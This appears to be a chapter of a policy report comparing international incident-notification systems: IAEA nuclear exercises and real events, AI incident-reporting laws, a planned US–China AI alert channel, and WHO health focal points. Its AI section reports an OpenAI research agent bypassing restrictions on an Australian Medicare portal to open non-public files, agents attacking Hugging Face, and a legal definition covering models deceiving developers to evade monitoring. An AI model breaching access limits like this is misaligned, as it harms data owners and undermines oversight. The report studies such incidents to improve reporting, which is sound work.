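Evaluation is another weak point, because the participants grade themselves. The published summary of the 2005 exercise had grades from only 8 of the 62 states. In 2013, 11 states and 6 organisations assessed whether they had met their objectives. The evaluators are often the people who ran the exercise, who know it well but also have a reason to think it went smoothly. In 2005, Martincic was both lead controller and lead evaluator for the international part. Of the 15 organisations and countries that named team leaders for both control and evaluation, 11 named the same people for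 both.

The reports are still useful. Many evaluators were frank, and ICAO graded the joint work of the international organisations unsatisfactory when two others graded it excellent. The evaluators' criticisms deserve more weight than their grades, since they gain nothing by inventing weaknesses. The message times are better evidence than either, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. The IAEA could improve the evaluation cheaply by asking each participant to let an official from another country grade its performance.

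The largest gap in what ConvEx-3 tests comes from the conditions for hosting it. A host must guarantee that it intends to stay in contact with the centre, so the accident state in the exercise is always willing to report. The exercise can show how quickly such a state sends its messages and whether they make sense, but not how other governments would manage if the accident state said nothing.

The IAEA could test at least the second part with the host's agreement. The host would report nothing for the first six hours while controllers gave radiation readings to its neighbours, a few at a time. The neighbours would have to compare their measurements, ask the centre for help and decide how to protect their people without any information from the plant. Morocco's exercise already included a 20-minute version of this, in which another government was to ask the IAEA about the explosion before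 Morocco had reported it. A six-hour silence would make the host look bad, which may be why no country has volunteered.

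## Judging the system by real events

In a real emergency, the accident state may have reasons to say little, and it has not promised to stay in contact with the Incident and Emergency Centre as it does in a ConvEx-3 exercise. The IAEA's yearly figures give a rough idea of how much states report. A drone strike on a power plant in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and a mislabelled notice from Slovenia show more about how they report.

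### What the yearly figures count

In 2024 the centre learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. That is about one every two days, which the IAEA describes as in line with recent years. Competent authorities reported some, and the centre learned of others from earthquake alerts or the press.

According to the IAEA, member states themselves reported 35 events on USIE, its protected website, between about mid-2024 and mid-2025. The site also carried more than 220 posts about Ukraine, and states used it to submit 22 ratings on the public severity scale.

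The gap between 178 and 35 suggests that the centre learns of many events from sources other than official messages. It does not show that governments kept quiet about 143 events, because the two periods only partly overlap and a state can also tell the centre about an event by telephone. The 178 may also include events that gave the state nothing to report, such as an earthquake that shook a reactor without damaging it.

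A breakdown of the 178 by source would be much more useful. The low number of official reports would be no cause for concern if most of the 178 came from earthquake alerts and turned out to be harmless, but it would be worrying if the centre had learned of 50 of them from the press before the competent authority said anything.

The figures on assistance cover what states have registered, not what they have sent. By the end of 2024, 43 of the 129 parties to the Assistance Convention, a third, had registered teams or equipment with RANET. Only Canada and the UAE added or updated an entry that year. The convention requires parties to identify what they could offer "within the limits of their capabilities", so a poor state with nothing to spare may have met its duty without registering anything.

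The IAEA is revising the RANET manual partly in view of recent requests for equipment, which shows that states do use the network. To judge how well RANET works, outsiders would need a yearly count of requests, offers and deliveries, with the time each took.

All these figures predate the war that began in Iran in February 2026. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) records that the IAEA's Board of Governors had the next yearly safety report to consider in September.

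### Barakah, 17 May 2026

The Barakah plant in Abu Dhabi has four reactors and supplies about a quarter of the UAE's electricity. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against neighbouring states. An official ceasefire was in place by May, but the conflict continued.

On Sunday 17 May, three drones entered the UAE from the direction of its western border. The country's defences intercepted two. The third hit an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear power plant and started a fire, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern after drone strike close to Barakah nuclear power plant*. Unit 3 lost outside power and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). No one was injured, and radiation levels stayed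 normal.

The loss of power was the serious part because a reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down. If the diesel generators had failed too, the fuel could eventually have melted.

The UAE told the IAEA about the strike, and the same day the IAEA posted on X that radiation levels were normal and that diesel generators were powering Unit 3. The UAE's nuclear regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, said in its own statement that the strike had not affected the plant's safety or the readiness of its essential systems. World Nuclear News quotes that statement at length, but the quoted passage does not mention the generators. Nuclear experts in other countries would have wanted to know about the generators first, so the IAEA's post was more useful on this point.

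Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, also spoke by phone with the UAE's foreign minister about the strike. On 19 May, after the plant had regained outside power, he briefed an emergency meeting of the United Nations Security Council. He warned that a direct hit could release a substantial amount of radioactivity and that people might then have to evacuate or stay indoors. A week later the Council condemned the strike.

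Governments and observers disagreed about who had sent the drones. The United Nations' meeting summary, *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, calls them Iranian. UAE defence officials said they had come from Iraq, and the Arms Control Association notes that nobody had independently verified who was responsible. The IAEA's post, as quoted, did not name an attacker. This was sensible, because other governments needed to know the plant's condition long before anyone could establish who had attacked it.

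### Was the UAE's report on time?

The press and United Nations accounts do not give the time of the strike or the time the UAE told the centre. The strike and the agency's post fell on the same date, so the UAE must have reported within a day, but that limit is far too wide to be useful. Bahrain's delegate told the Security Council that the UAE had "immediately" contacted the IAEA and neighbouring countries, but he was praising an ally and gave no times. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the first message went through USIE or by telephone.

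Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the report was timely, and it is unclear which time limit would apply. The two-hour limit suggested in the operations manual starts when a general emergency is declared, and none of the accounts mentions such a declaration. There was no release, so the UAE probably had no duty to notify under the Early Notification Convention either, unless its experts thought a release across the border was likely.

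The best evidence of a prompt report comes from a six-member IAEA expert mission that visited the UAE from 12 to 20 October at the government's request. The team visited the damaged area and the emergency facilities, and met staff from the plant and the regulator. It found that the response had included prompt notification of national and international authorities, according to Gulf News' *Gargash welcomes IAEA recognition of UAE's nuclear safety response* (2026). Karine Herviou, who heads the IAEA's safety and security department, said the operator had kept the incident from getting worse, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA commends UAE's emergency response to May 17 Barakah nuclear plant incident* (2026).

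The mission also recommended that the UAE strengthen its emergency arrangements, make critical infrastructure more resilient and improve coordination between the organisations involved, according to Gulf News' *IAEA commends UAE emergency response at Barakah plant* (2026). These recommendations could apply to almost any country with a nuclear plant, so we can learn little from them about what went wrong on the day.

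Amgad Shokr, the director of the Incident and Emergency Centre, led the mission, according to UA.News' *IAEA assesses UAE response to drone strike on Barakah NPP*. He was well placed to judge the notification, because his own staff would have received it and should have a record of the time. But his office had taken part in the exchange he was assessing, and the UAE, the other party, had invited the mission. "Prompt" could mean ten minutes or five hours. The IAEA and the UAE could show how prompt the notification was by publishing the times of the strike and the first message, and it is hard to see how either would help an attacker.

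Barakah was still a better test than a drill in one respect, because the strike came on a Sunday, part of the weekend in both Abu Dhabi and Vienna, and no two-week window for it had been announced in advance. However, the UAE had hosted a ConvEx-3 exercise in 2021, so it was probably better prepared than most countries.

### Ukraine: IAEA staff inside the plants

The centre normally depends on what governments tell it. In Ukraine the IAEA also has its own staff on site. Throughout 2024 it kept staff at five nuclear sites: the Khmelnytskyy, Rivne, South Ukraine and Zaporizhzhya power plants, and Chornobyl.

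These teams can confirm some things themselves. On 16 September 2025, the team at Zaporizhzhya heard shelling close to the site and saw black smoke rising from three places, according to an IAEA statement reproduced in Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. The team relied on the plant for other details. A team at the plant cannot tell who fired a shell by hearing it explode, and it cannot watch every substation that the plant's power supply depends on.

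Damage to that supply has been one of the main dangers. By early October 2025, Zaporizhzhya had been on emergency back-up electricity for ten days, compared with about one day for Unit 3 at Barakah. Grossi was discussing repairs with both Russia and Ukraine. In March 2026, the UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* cited an IAEA report of repeated damage to power lines, switching systems and substations.

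Zaporizhzhya also raises a legal problem that has not come up in the exercises. The Early Notification Convention covers facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine has jurisdiction over the plant, but Russia seized it and has control. Both are parties to the convention. After an accident, the IAEA could receive two conflicting notifications, or none if each government expected the other to report. The IAEA's team could at least describe what it had seen while the legal dispute continued.

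Posts about the war have made USIE more like a news service. There were more than 220 in a year, or over four a week, and they outnumbered the other events that states reported by about six to one. The IAEA also publishes numbered statements on Ukraine, and had reached number 314 by 16 September 2025, about one every four days since Russia's full-scale invasion. Regular updates help governments follow a long crisis, but an officer who has seen hundreds of posts about the same plants may not notice at once that the latest is urgent. The alert for a radioactive release should therefore look and sound different from the alert for a routine update.

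The arrangement would be hard to repeat elsewhere. It needs the consent of the government concerned and, at an occupied plant, the cooperation of the forces that hold it. It also needs staff willing to work in a war zone.

### Iran: a regulator that did not reply

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran, including Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran's authorities were in touch with the IAEA at first, and on the first day of the strikes they confirmed that the Natanz enrichment plant had been hit and reported no elevated radiation levels. The agency could pass this on but had no inspectors in the damaged buildings to check it.

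Contact then became more difficult. By 2 March 2026, Iran had given the agency neither reports on the damaged facilities nor access to them, according to the IAEA (2026). The agency had not been able to check Iran's stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months. Iran's safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check that nuclear material is not going into weapons, requires both the reports and the access. Failing to provide them is different from failing to report an emergency, but it also affects emergency work, because nobody can estimate what a damaged building might release without knowing what is inside.

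When the war resumed on 28 February 2026, the centre assigned a dedicated team to gather information and tried to contact Iran's nuclear regulator. On 2 March Grossi told the Board of Governors that the regulator had not yet responded. In another statement that day, the IAEA (2026) said that the conflict was limiting communications. The regulator's staff may have had no working line, left their offices or been ordered not to reply, and the centre in Vienna would not have been able to tell which.

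The centre therefore turned to Iran's neighbours. A regional safety monitoring network went on alert, and no country bordering Iran had detected radiation above its usual background level. Grossi added that the agency had no indication that any nuclear facility had been hit.

This was useful to the neighbours, who could see no reason to move people indoors. It was much weaker evidence about conditions inside Iran, because a damaged building can hold its contamination in, and a release can stay close to the site or drift away from the nearest foreign monitor. The agency was right to say that it had "no indication" of a hit, rather than that there had been none.

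Some information was reaching the agency in Vienna later that month, when it reported a projectile incident 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. In June, the IAEA (2026) said the centre was operating around the clock and that experts were on standby to travel to the region. Inspectors had stopped all field verification in Iran in February.

### The exercise form at Krško

Governments can also make mistakes when they are trying to report. On 4 June 2008, cooling water leaked at Krško, Slovenia's only nuclear power plant. The plant detected the leak at 15:07 and shut down the reactor at 20:10 (Dalton, 2008, *Provisional Level 0 INES Rating For Incident At Slovenia's Krsko*). Nothing escaped into the environment, and the event received a provisional rating of level 0, the lowest on the international scale.

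The Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration, the country's regulator, said it nevertheless informed the IAEA, neighbouring countries and ECURIE, the EU's alert system. According to a paper from the German parliament, the alert reached the European Commission at 17:38. The Commission sent it to all 27 member states.

Slovenia sent at least one of its notices on a form marked as an exercise. Its environment minister, Janez Podobnik, admitted this the next day and called it a human error, DW reported. *Slovenia Nuclear Incident Sparks International Outcry*, by Bos, reports that his Austrian counterpart, Josef Pröll, complained that Slovenia had first told Austria, Italy and Hungary that the leak was only an exercise.

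Accounts differ on who received which form:

- Bellona (2008) reported that the neighbours received the exercise form and the Commission the correct one;
- World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* suggested that the wrong form may have gone to ECURIE; and
- Nuclear Engineering International's *Krsko coolant concern* said that the EU's own warning told some governments it was a training exercise.

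Bellona's version fits the two ministers' statements best and explains why the Commission sent a real alert. None of the three specifies which form the IAEA received.

The leak had no safety significance but caused too much alarm across Europe, while neighbouring countries were not concerned enough. If it had been serious, those neighbours could have lost hours of preparation time. A telephone call after the form would have cleared up the confusion in a minute.

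Exercises may have contributed to the error. An officer who has filled in the exercise form several times but never the real one may pick up the familiar form under pressure. The IAEA's exercise website removes the risk of picking up the wrong paper form, but officials can still log in to the wrong site, and frequent exercises could make that a habit. In the year to mid-2025, the IAEA and its members used the exercise site for more than 28 exercises, while states reported 35 events on the real one. The two sites should look so different that nobody could confuse them, even in the middle of the night.

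### When a state stays silent

If the centre hears of a possible emergency from the press or another government, it asks the competent authority of the state concerned whether the report is true. It also offers its good offices, meaning its help as an intermediary. For example, it might find experts for a government that is unsure what has happened, or carry messages between two governments that do not speak to each other.

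A state can ignore the IAEA's questions and decline its offer of help. The Soviet Union said nothing for two days after Chernobyl, and no government has accepted responsibility for the ruthenium-106 that monitoring stations detected across Europe in autumn 2017.

The centre can collect evidence from outside. By mid-2025, 54 states were sharing radiation readings through the International Radiation Monitoring Information System. The IAEA also runs an alert system for earthquakes and other natural hazards, so the centre can ask about a plant before anyone there has reported damage. Neither system helps much with a cooling failure that has not yet caused a radioactive release.

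The centre can probably put the most pressure on an unresponsive government by telling other governments that it has asked and had no answer, as Grossi did over Iran. They then know not to assume that all is well, and those with an embassy in the country or better relations with its government can ask for themselves. The IAEA should do this sparingly in the first hours, because an official who is still checking the facts may resent a public complaint and become less willing to talk.

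Member states also want faster reports. After their competent authorities met in Vienna in June 2024, the IAEA began working with them to make sure they promptly report events that the public could perceive as emergencies, and update those reports often. This would help with events like the earthquake in Japan, but it depends on each government's cooperation.

### Ability and willingness

Drills can improve a state's ability to report an accident, but its willingness depends on how much reporting would harm the government, and reporting a simulated accident does almost no harm.

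The attack on Barakah was a fairly easy test of a government's willingness to report. The UAE was the victim, no radioactive material was released, and reporting the attack brought sympathy and high-level international attention within days. Japan's message just over an hour after the 2024 earthquake is also encouraging, but a government has little reason to hide an earthquake. Neither case shows what either government would do if its own operator's mistake had contaminated a neighbour's farmland.

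Krško comes closer, because the fault was inside the plant. Slovenia reported it within hours but used the wrong form. Austria had good reason to object, and Slovenia had to apologise. But an official elsewhere who read the headlines might have concluded that it is safer not to report a minor leak. Governments that want early reports should be careful how they respond when a neighbour makes a mistake in one.

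A record of prompt reports also makes the system look better than it is, because accidents that governments successfully hide never enter the record. The IAEA could reduce this bias by starting from events that others detected first, such as strong earthquakes near reactors or unusual readings at a border, and counting how often the state had reported before the centre asked. If 40 of the 178 events in 2024 had needed a report and the competent authorities had already sent 30, the rate would be 75 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the centre should have most of the information it needs to calculate the real ones.

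Such a rate would still combine states that could not answer with states that chose not to. The centre could distinguish some of them by sending a routine test message alongside its question. If a contact point acknowledged the test within minutes but left the question unanswered for a day, the centre would know that the connection was working.

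## Reporting AI incidents under today's rules

A government can warn others about an AI incident only after learning of it. It will usually depend on the company that built the model for this information, much as a nuclear regulator depends on a plant's operator, because the company holds the records of what the model did. An AI incident report is a company's mandatory or voluntary report to a public authority. As of December 2026, the European Union and California require such reports from developers of the most capable models, and New York will from 1 January 2027.

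### The legal duties

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
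- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act gives these providers no deadline in days, but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does. A company that signs the code promises to send a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still report without undue delay, though it can dispute what "undue delay" means.

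A power cut has to be reported sooner than a death, presumably because the drafters thought an infrastructure failure could spread while officials waited.

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its deadlines are much the same, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the rules for these systems. According to the National Law Review, the law came into force in July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

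California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or gains unauthorised access to them, and a death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
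- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm; or
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

After amendments in 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition but sets a much shorter deadline.

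| | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious incident; the code also lists serious cyber security breaches | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
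| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the company becomes aware of the incident | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Same | Exempt from the public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Broadly as in California |
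| Duty to tell other governments | None outside the EU | National authority must tell the European Commission; none outside the EU | None; the state may forward reports to the federal government | None abroad |

New York's starting point is the one that the governor's office gave when it announced the act in December 2025.

Under California's 24-hour rule, the developer must tell a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction over the danger. Reports under the 15-day rule go to the Office of Emergency Services, which already runs a state warning centre around the clock. The office is therefore the nearest thing in these laws to a national warning point, although SB 53 does not require the report to go to the warning centre.

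### What the deadlines leave out

Even the 24-hour limit is longer than the two hours the IAEA suggests for notifying its centre of a general emergency. A longer limit is reasonable for many AI incidents, because a company may need days to work out whether its model caused the harm. But the rules allow companies to report before they finish investigating, so a company has no good legal reason to wait until it understands everything. A signatory to the EU code updates its first report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then has 60 days to send a final report. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and California lets a developer amend its report later.

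None of the four reporting deadlines starts to run until the company knows about the incident. A developer that checks its records once a year could therefore report an incident 12 months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The EU's duty to "keep track" of serious incidents gives the Commission some grounds to object, but it does not set how often a company must check.

None of these laws requires a government to send an AI alert either. The AI Act comes closest, because a national authority that learns of a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately notify the Commission. Article 78 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if they have already agreed on how to protect it. Officials would have to negotiate such an agreement before an incident, because they would not have time afterwards.

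### The channel between the United States and China

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments' accounts matched closely, except that the US account called the technology "super intelligence".

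The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

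Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different answers about which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Only Triolo's trigger would cover an agent that broke into a minor government website and took nothing important.

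One argument for the lower threshold is that a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its systems cannot easily tell an accident from an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either country would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An early message could help even if the damage were small, but it would not prove that the incident was an accident, since a government that had launched an attack could send the same message.

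Triolo also told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Under SB 53, a developer in San Francisco could take 15 days to report to the state, which would then decide whether to forward the report to Washington. Unless the company had told the federal government directly, American officials might have nothing to send to Beijing for weeks.

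The United States and China made little visible progress in November on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that they had agreed to set it up (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but he gave no starting date or details of how they would handle alerts (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

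Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. The next day, Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was the leaders' agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That report does not mention the incident channel.

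The channel has political approval at the highest level, but neither government has publicly named a person to answer it. Officials may have agreed on more in private. Other governments could not rely on it, because it is only for the two countries.

### The institutes' network and the OECD

The national AI safety and security institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Australia, but not China. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint tests on AI models, so their specialists know each other. That would help in an emergency, but the network has not announced any arrangement for alerts.

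The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has done more on the content of reports. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 pieces of information that a report could contain, seven of them mandatory. No government or company has to use the framework, but a report that follows it is incomplete without those seven. If national authorities adopted it, they could compare their reports without translating one country's categories into another's.

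The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. One entry, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (OECD, 2026), covers a failure that affected users in the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. An AI system wrote the summary, and a notice warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. According to the entry, the outage itself did not cause harm as the monitor's framework defines it. The monitor is useful for studying trends, but a duty officer could not act on an entry like this, which can appear only after journalists have reported the incident.

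The table compares what each arrangement has announced.

| | Named contacts | Duty officer | Form | Deadline | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | No | No | No | No | No |
| Institutes' network | Member institutes, but no emergency contacts | No | No | No | Joint tests of models, but not of alerts |
| OECD | No emergency contacts | No | Common list of contents | No | No |

### The Medicare case

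In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending bypassed the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is still a good test of reporting because the Australian parliament has since received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, which is given here in Australian dates.

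| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety offices hear of it | 92 |
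| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

OpenAI's email reached Australia just under 83 days after the breach. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia, and the email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days, but that mixes US and Australian dates.

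Detection took about 54 of those days. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. Searching that many runs is slow, and in early October the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to check about 50 petabytes of data. But OpenAI might have caught the agent in June by monitoring it as it worked.

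Australia did no better at detecting the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The remaining 29 days were a delay in reporting, and the delay may have been longer, since OpenAI's staff may have known before 12 August. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that this was a mistake and that it is better to tell those affected "even with partial information". OpenAI also apologised publicly and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according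 to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The wish to be certain is a weak explanation here, though it is understandable and governments with a damaged reactor feel it too. Services Australia could have checked its own server as soon as it knew where to look. Until it did, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

OpenAI had opportunities to disclose the Medicare breach sooner. Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. On 5 September, after criticism over an earlier unreported incident, the company promised a framework for reporting attacks by "escaped AI agents", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report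 AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). By that date, the Medicare breach had been in OpenAI's internal records for at least 24 days.

Albanese complained to OpenAI about the delay and expressed "extreme concern". His complaint was fair, but the documents show that the government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked it once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, although the agency had a security operations centre that worked around the clock. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

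The IAEA's ConvEx-1b drill tests for both of these delays. OpenAI chose a poor address for something this important, but it is less clear which one it should have used, since Australia had no dedicated contact for AI incident reports.

### Would the rules have helped?

If the overseas deadlines had applied and OpenAI had learned of the breach on 12 August, its report would have been due by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, 17 August under the EU code's five-day limit and 27 August under California's 15-day limit. Even California's deadline would have brought the report forward by two weeks. None would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the breach.

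But probably none of them applied. Nobody died or was injured, and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI, so the breach does not seem to meet California's test. New York's law was not in force. The EU code mentions cyberattacks, but the Act's definition of a serious incident probably does not cover access to aggregate health statistics in Australia. OpenAI could also argue that an internal agent is not a model on the European market. Even if one of these laws had required a report, it would have gone to officials in California, New York or the EU, who would have had no duty to tell the Australian government.

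Australia had no rule of its own requiring companies to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* notes. HeadTopics says the agent broke no existing law, but no court has considered the question. The police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has therefore agreed only to consider a reporting duty, but it has said it will introduce AI legislation in 2027, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would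 welcome such a duty. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a company that fears punishment for what it finds has a reason not to search its records.

The government has not settled the deadline. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between finding a software vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, even a 72-hour limit would be too long for an incident that reveals an unpatched flaw. A short first notice within hours, followed by a full report, would suit such cases better.

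Albanese said national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify the government of incidents. Above all, the standards should name a contact address that someone monitors at night and the official that person must call.

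## Learning from contact-point networks in public health and cyber security

Governments also use named contacts and regular tests to warn each other about disease outbreaks and to communicate about cyber incidents. The health network is based on a binding treaty, like the nuclear one, while the cyber directory is voluntary. Together, they give some evidence of which parts of the nuclear design work elsewhere and which parts governments refuse.

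### Health focal points

The International Health Regulations require their 196 parties to report disease outbreaks and other health emergencies that could spread across borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the system. WHO's member states rewrote the regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic.

Each party must name an office, not one person, as its national focal point, and WHO must be able to reach it at all times. The office sends the state's notifications, passes WHO's messages to the ministries concerned and collects their replies. The nuclear network divides this work between the warning point and the competent authorities.

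By 2012 all but one of the parties to the International Health Regulations had named a focal point, according to Hardiman's *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (2012). The regulations also require focal points to confirm their contact details every year, while the IAEA centre only requests this of its contact points.

Under the International Health Regulations, a government should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. It then has 24 hours to notify WHO if the event qualifies. Officials can therefore take three days, compared with the two hours that the IAEA's manual suggests for a general emergency. Some difference is reasonable, because doctors often need longer to identify a new disease than engineers need to see that a reactor is losing coolant. But the 24 hours start only when officials finish their assessment, which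 gives a government that is nervous about reporting a reason to prolong it.

A decision instrument in the regulations helps officials judge what to report. Four diseases always count: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
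- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. Officials can still disagree about what counts as "serious" or "unusual", but the instrument gives a duty officer much more guidance than the nuclear treaty's undefined "radiological safety significance". Officials can also use it before they know the cause of an outbreak.

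WHO can ask a state to verify reports from the press or other unofficial sources without waiting for the state to notify it, and the state must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to work with WHO and the risk is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments. The Incident and Emergency Centre can make similar requests, but the nuclear treaty sets no deadline for answering them.

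The 24-hour deadline does not guarantee a prompt answer. On 31 December 2019, WHO noticed online reports of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the deadline. WHO had no penalty to impose for the delay.

### How well the focal points perform

Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) surveyed all 196 focal points in October and November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and received answers from 121 (62 per cent). *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences in carrying out their functions* reports that over 10 per cent of respondents said their country had no system for keeping the focal point reachable at all times, and about 17 per cent lacked adequate information technology.

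The true shares are probably higher, because the 75 focal points that did not answer, despite several reminders, may well include the hardest to reach, and because officials tend to describe their own offices favorably.

Notifications were also slow. Once they had decided that an event was notifiable, 69 per cent of the focal points that responded usually took 24 to 48 hours to tell WHO, and 28 per cent took 48 to 72 hours. Some of the first group may have just met the 24-hour limit, but the second group usually missed it by at least a day.

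WHO's office for the Western Pacific has tested focal points almost every year since 2008, in an exercise called Crystal. On average it has reached 99 per cent of the participating countries and areas by email but only 64 per cent by telephone. The email figure overstates how reachable the focal points are, because it leaves out countries that did not take part and the organisers could use alternative contact details if a country had supplied them.

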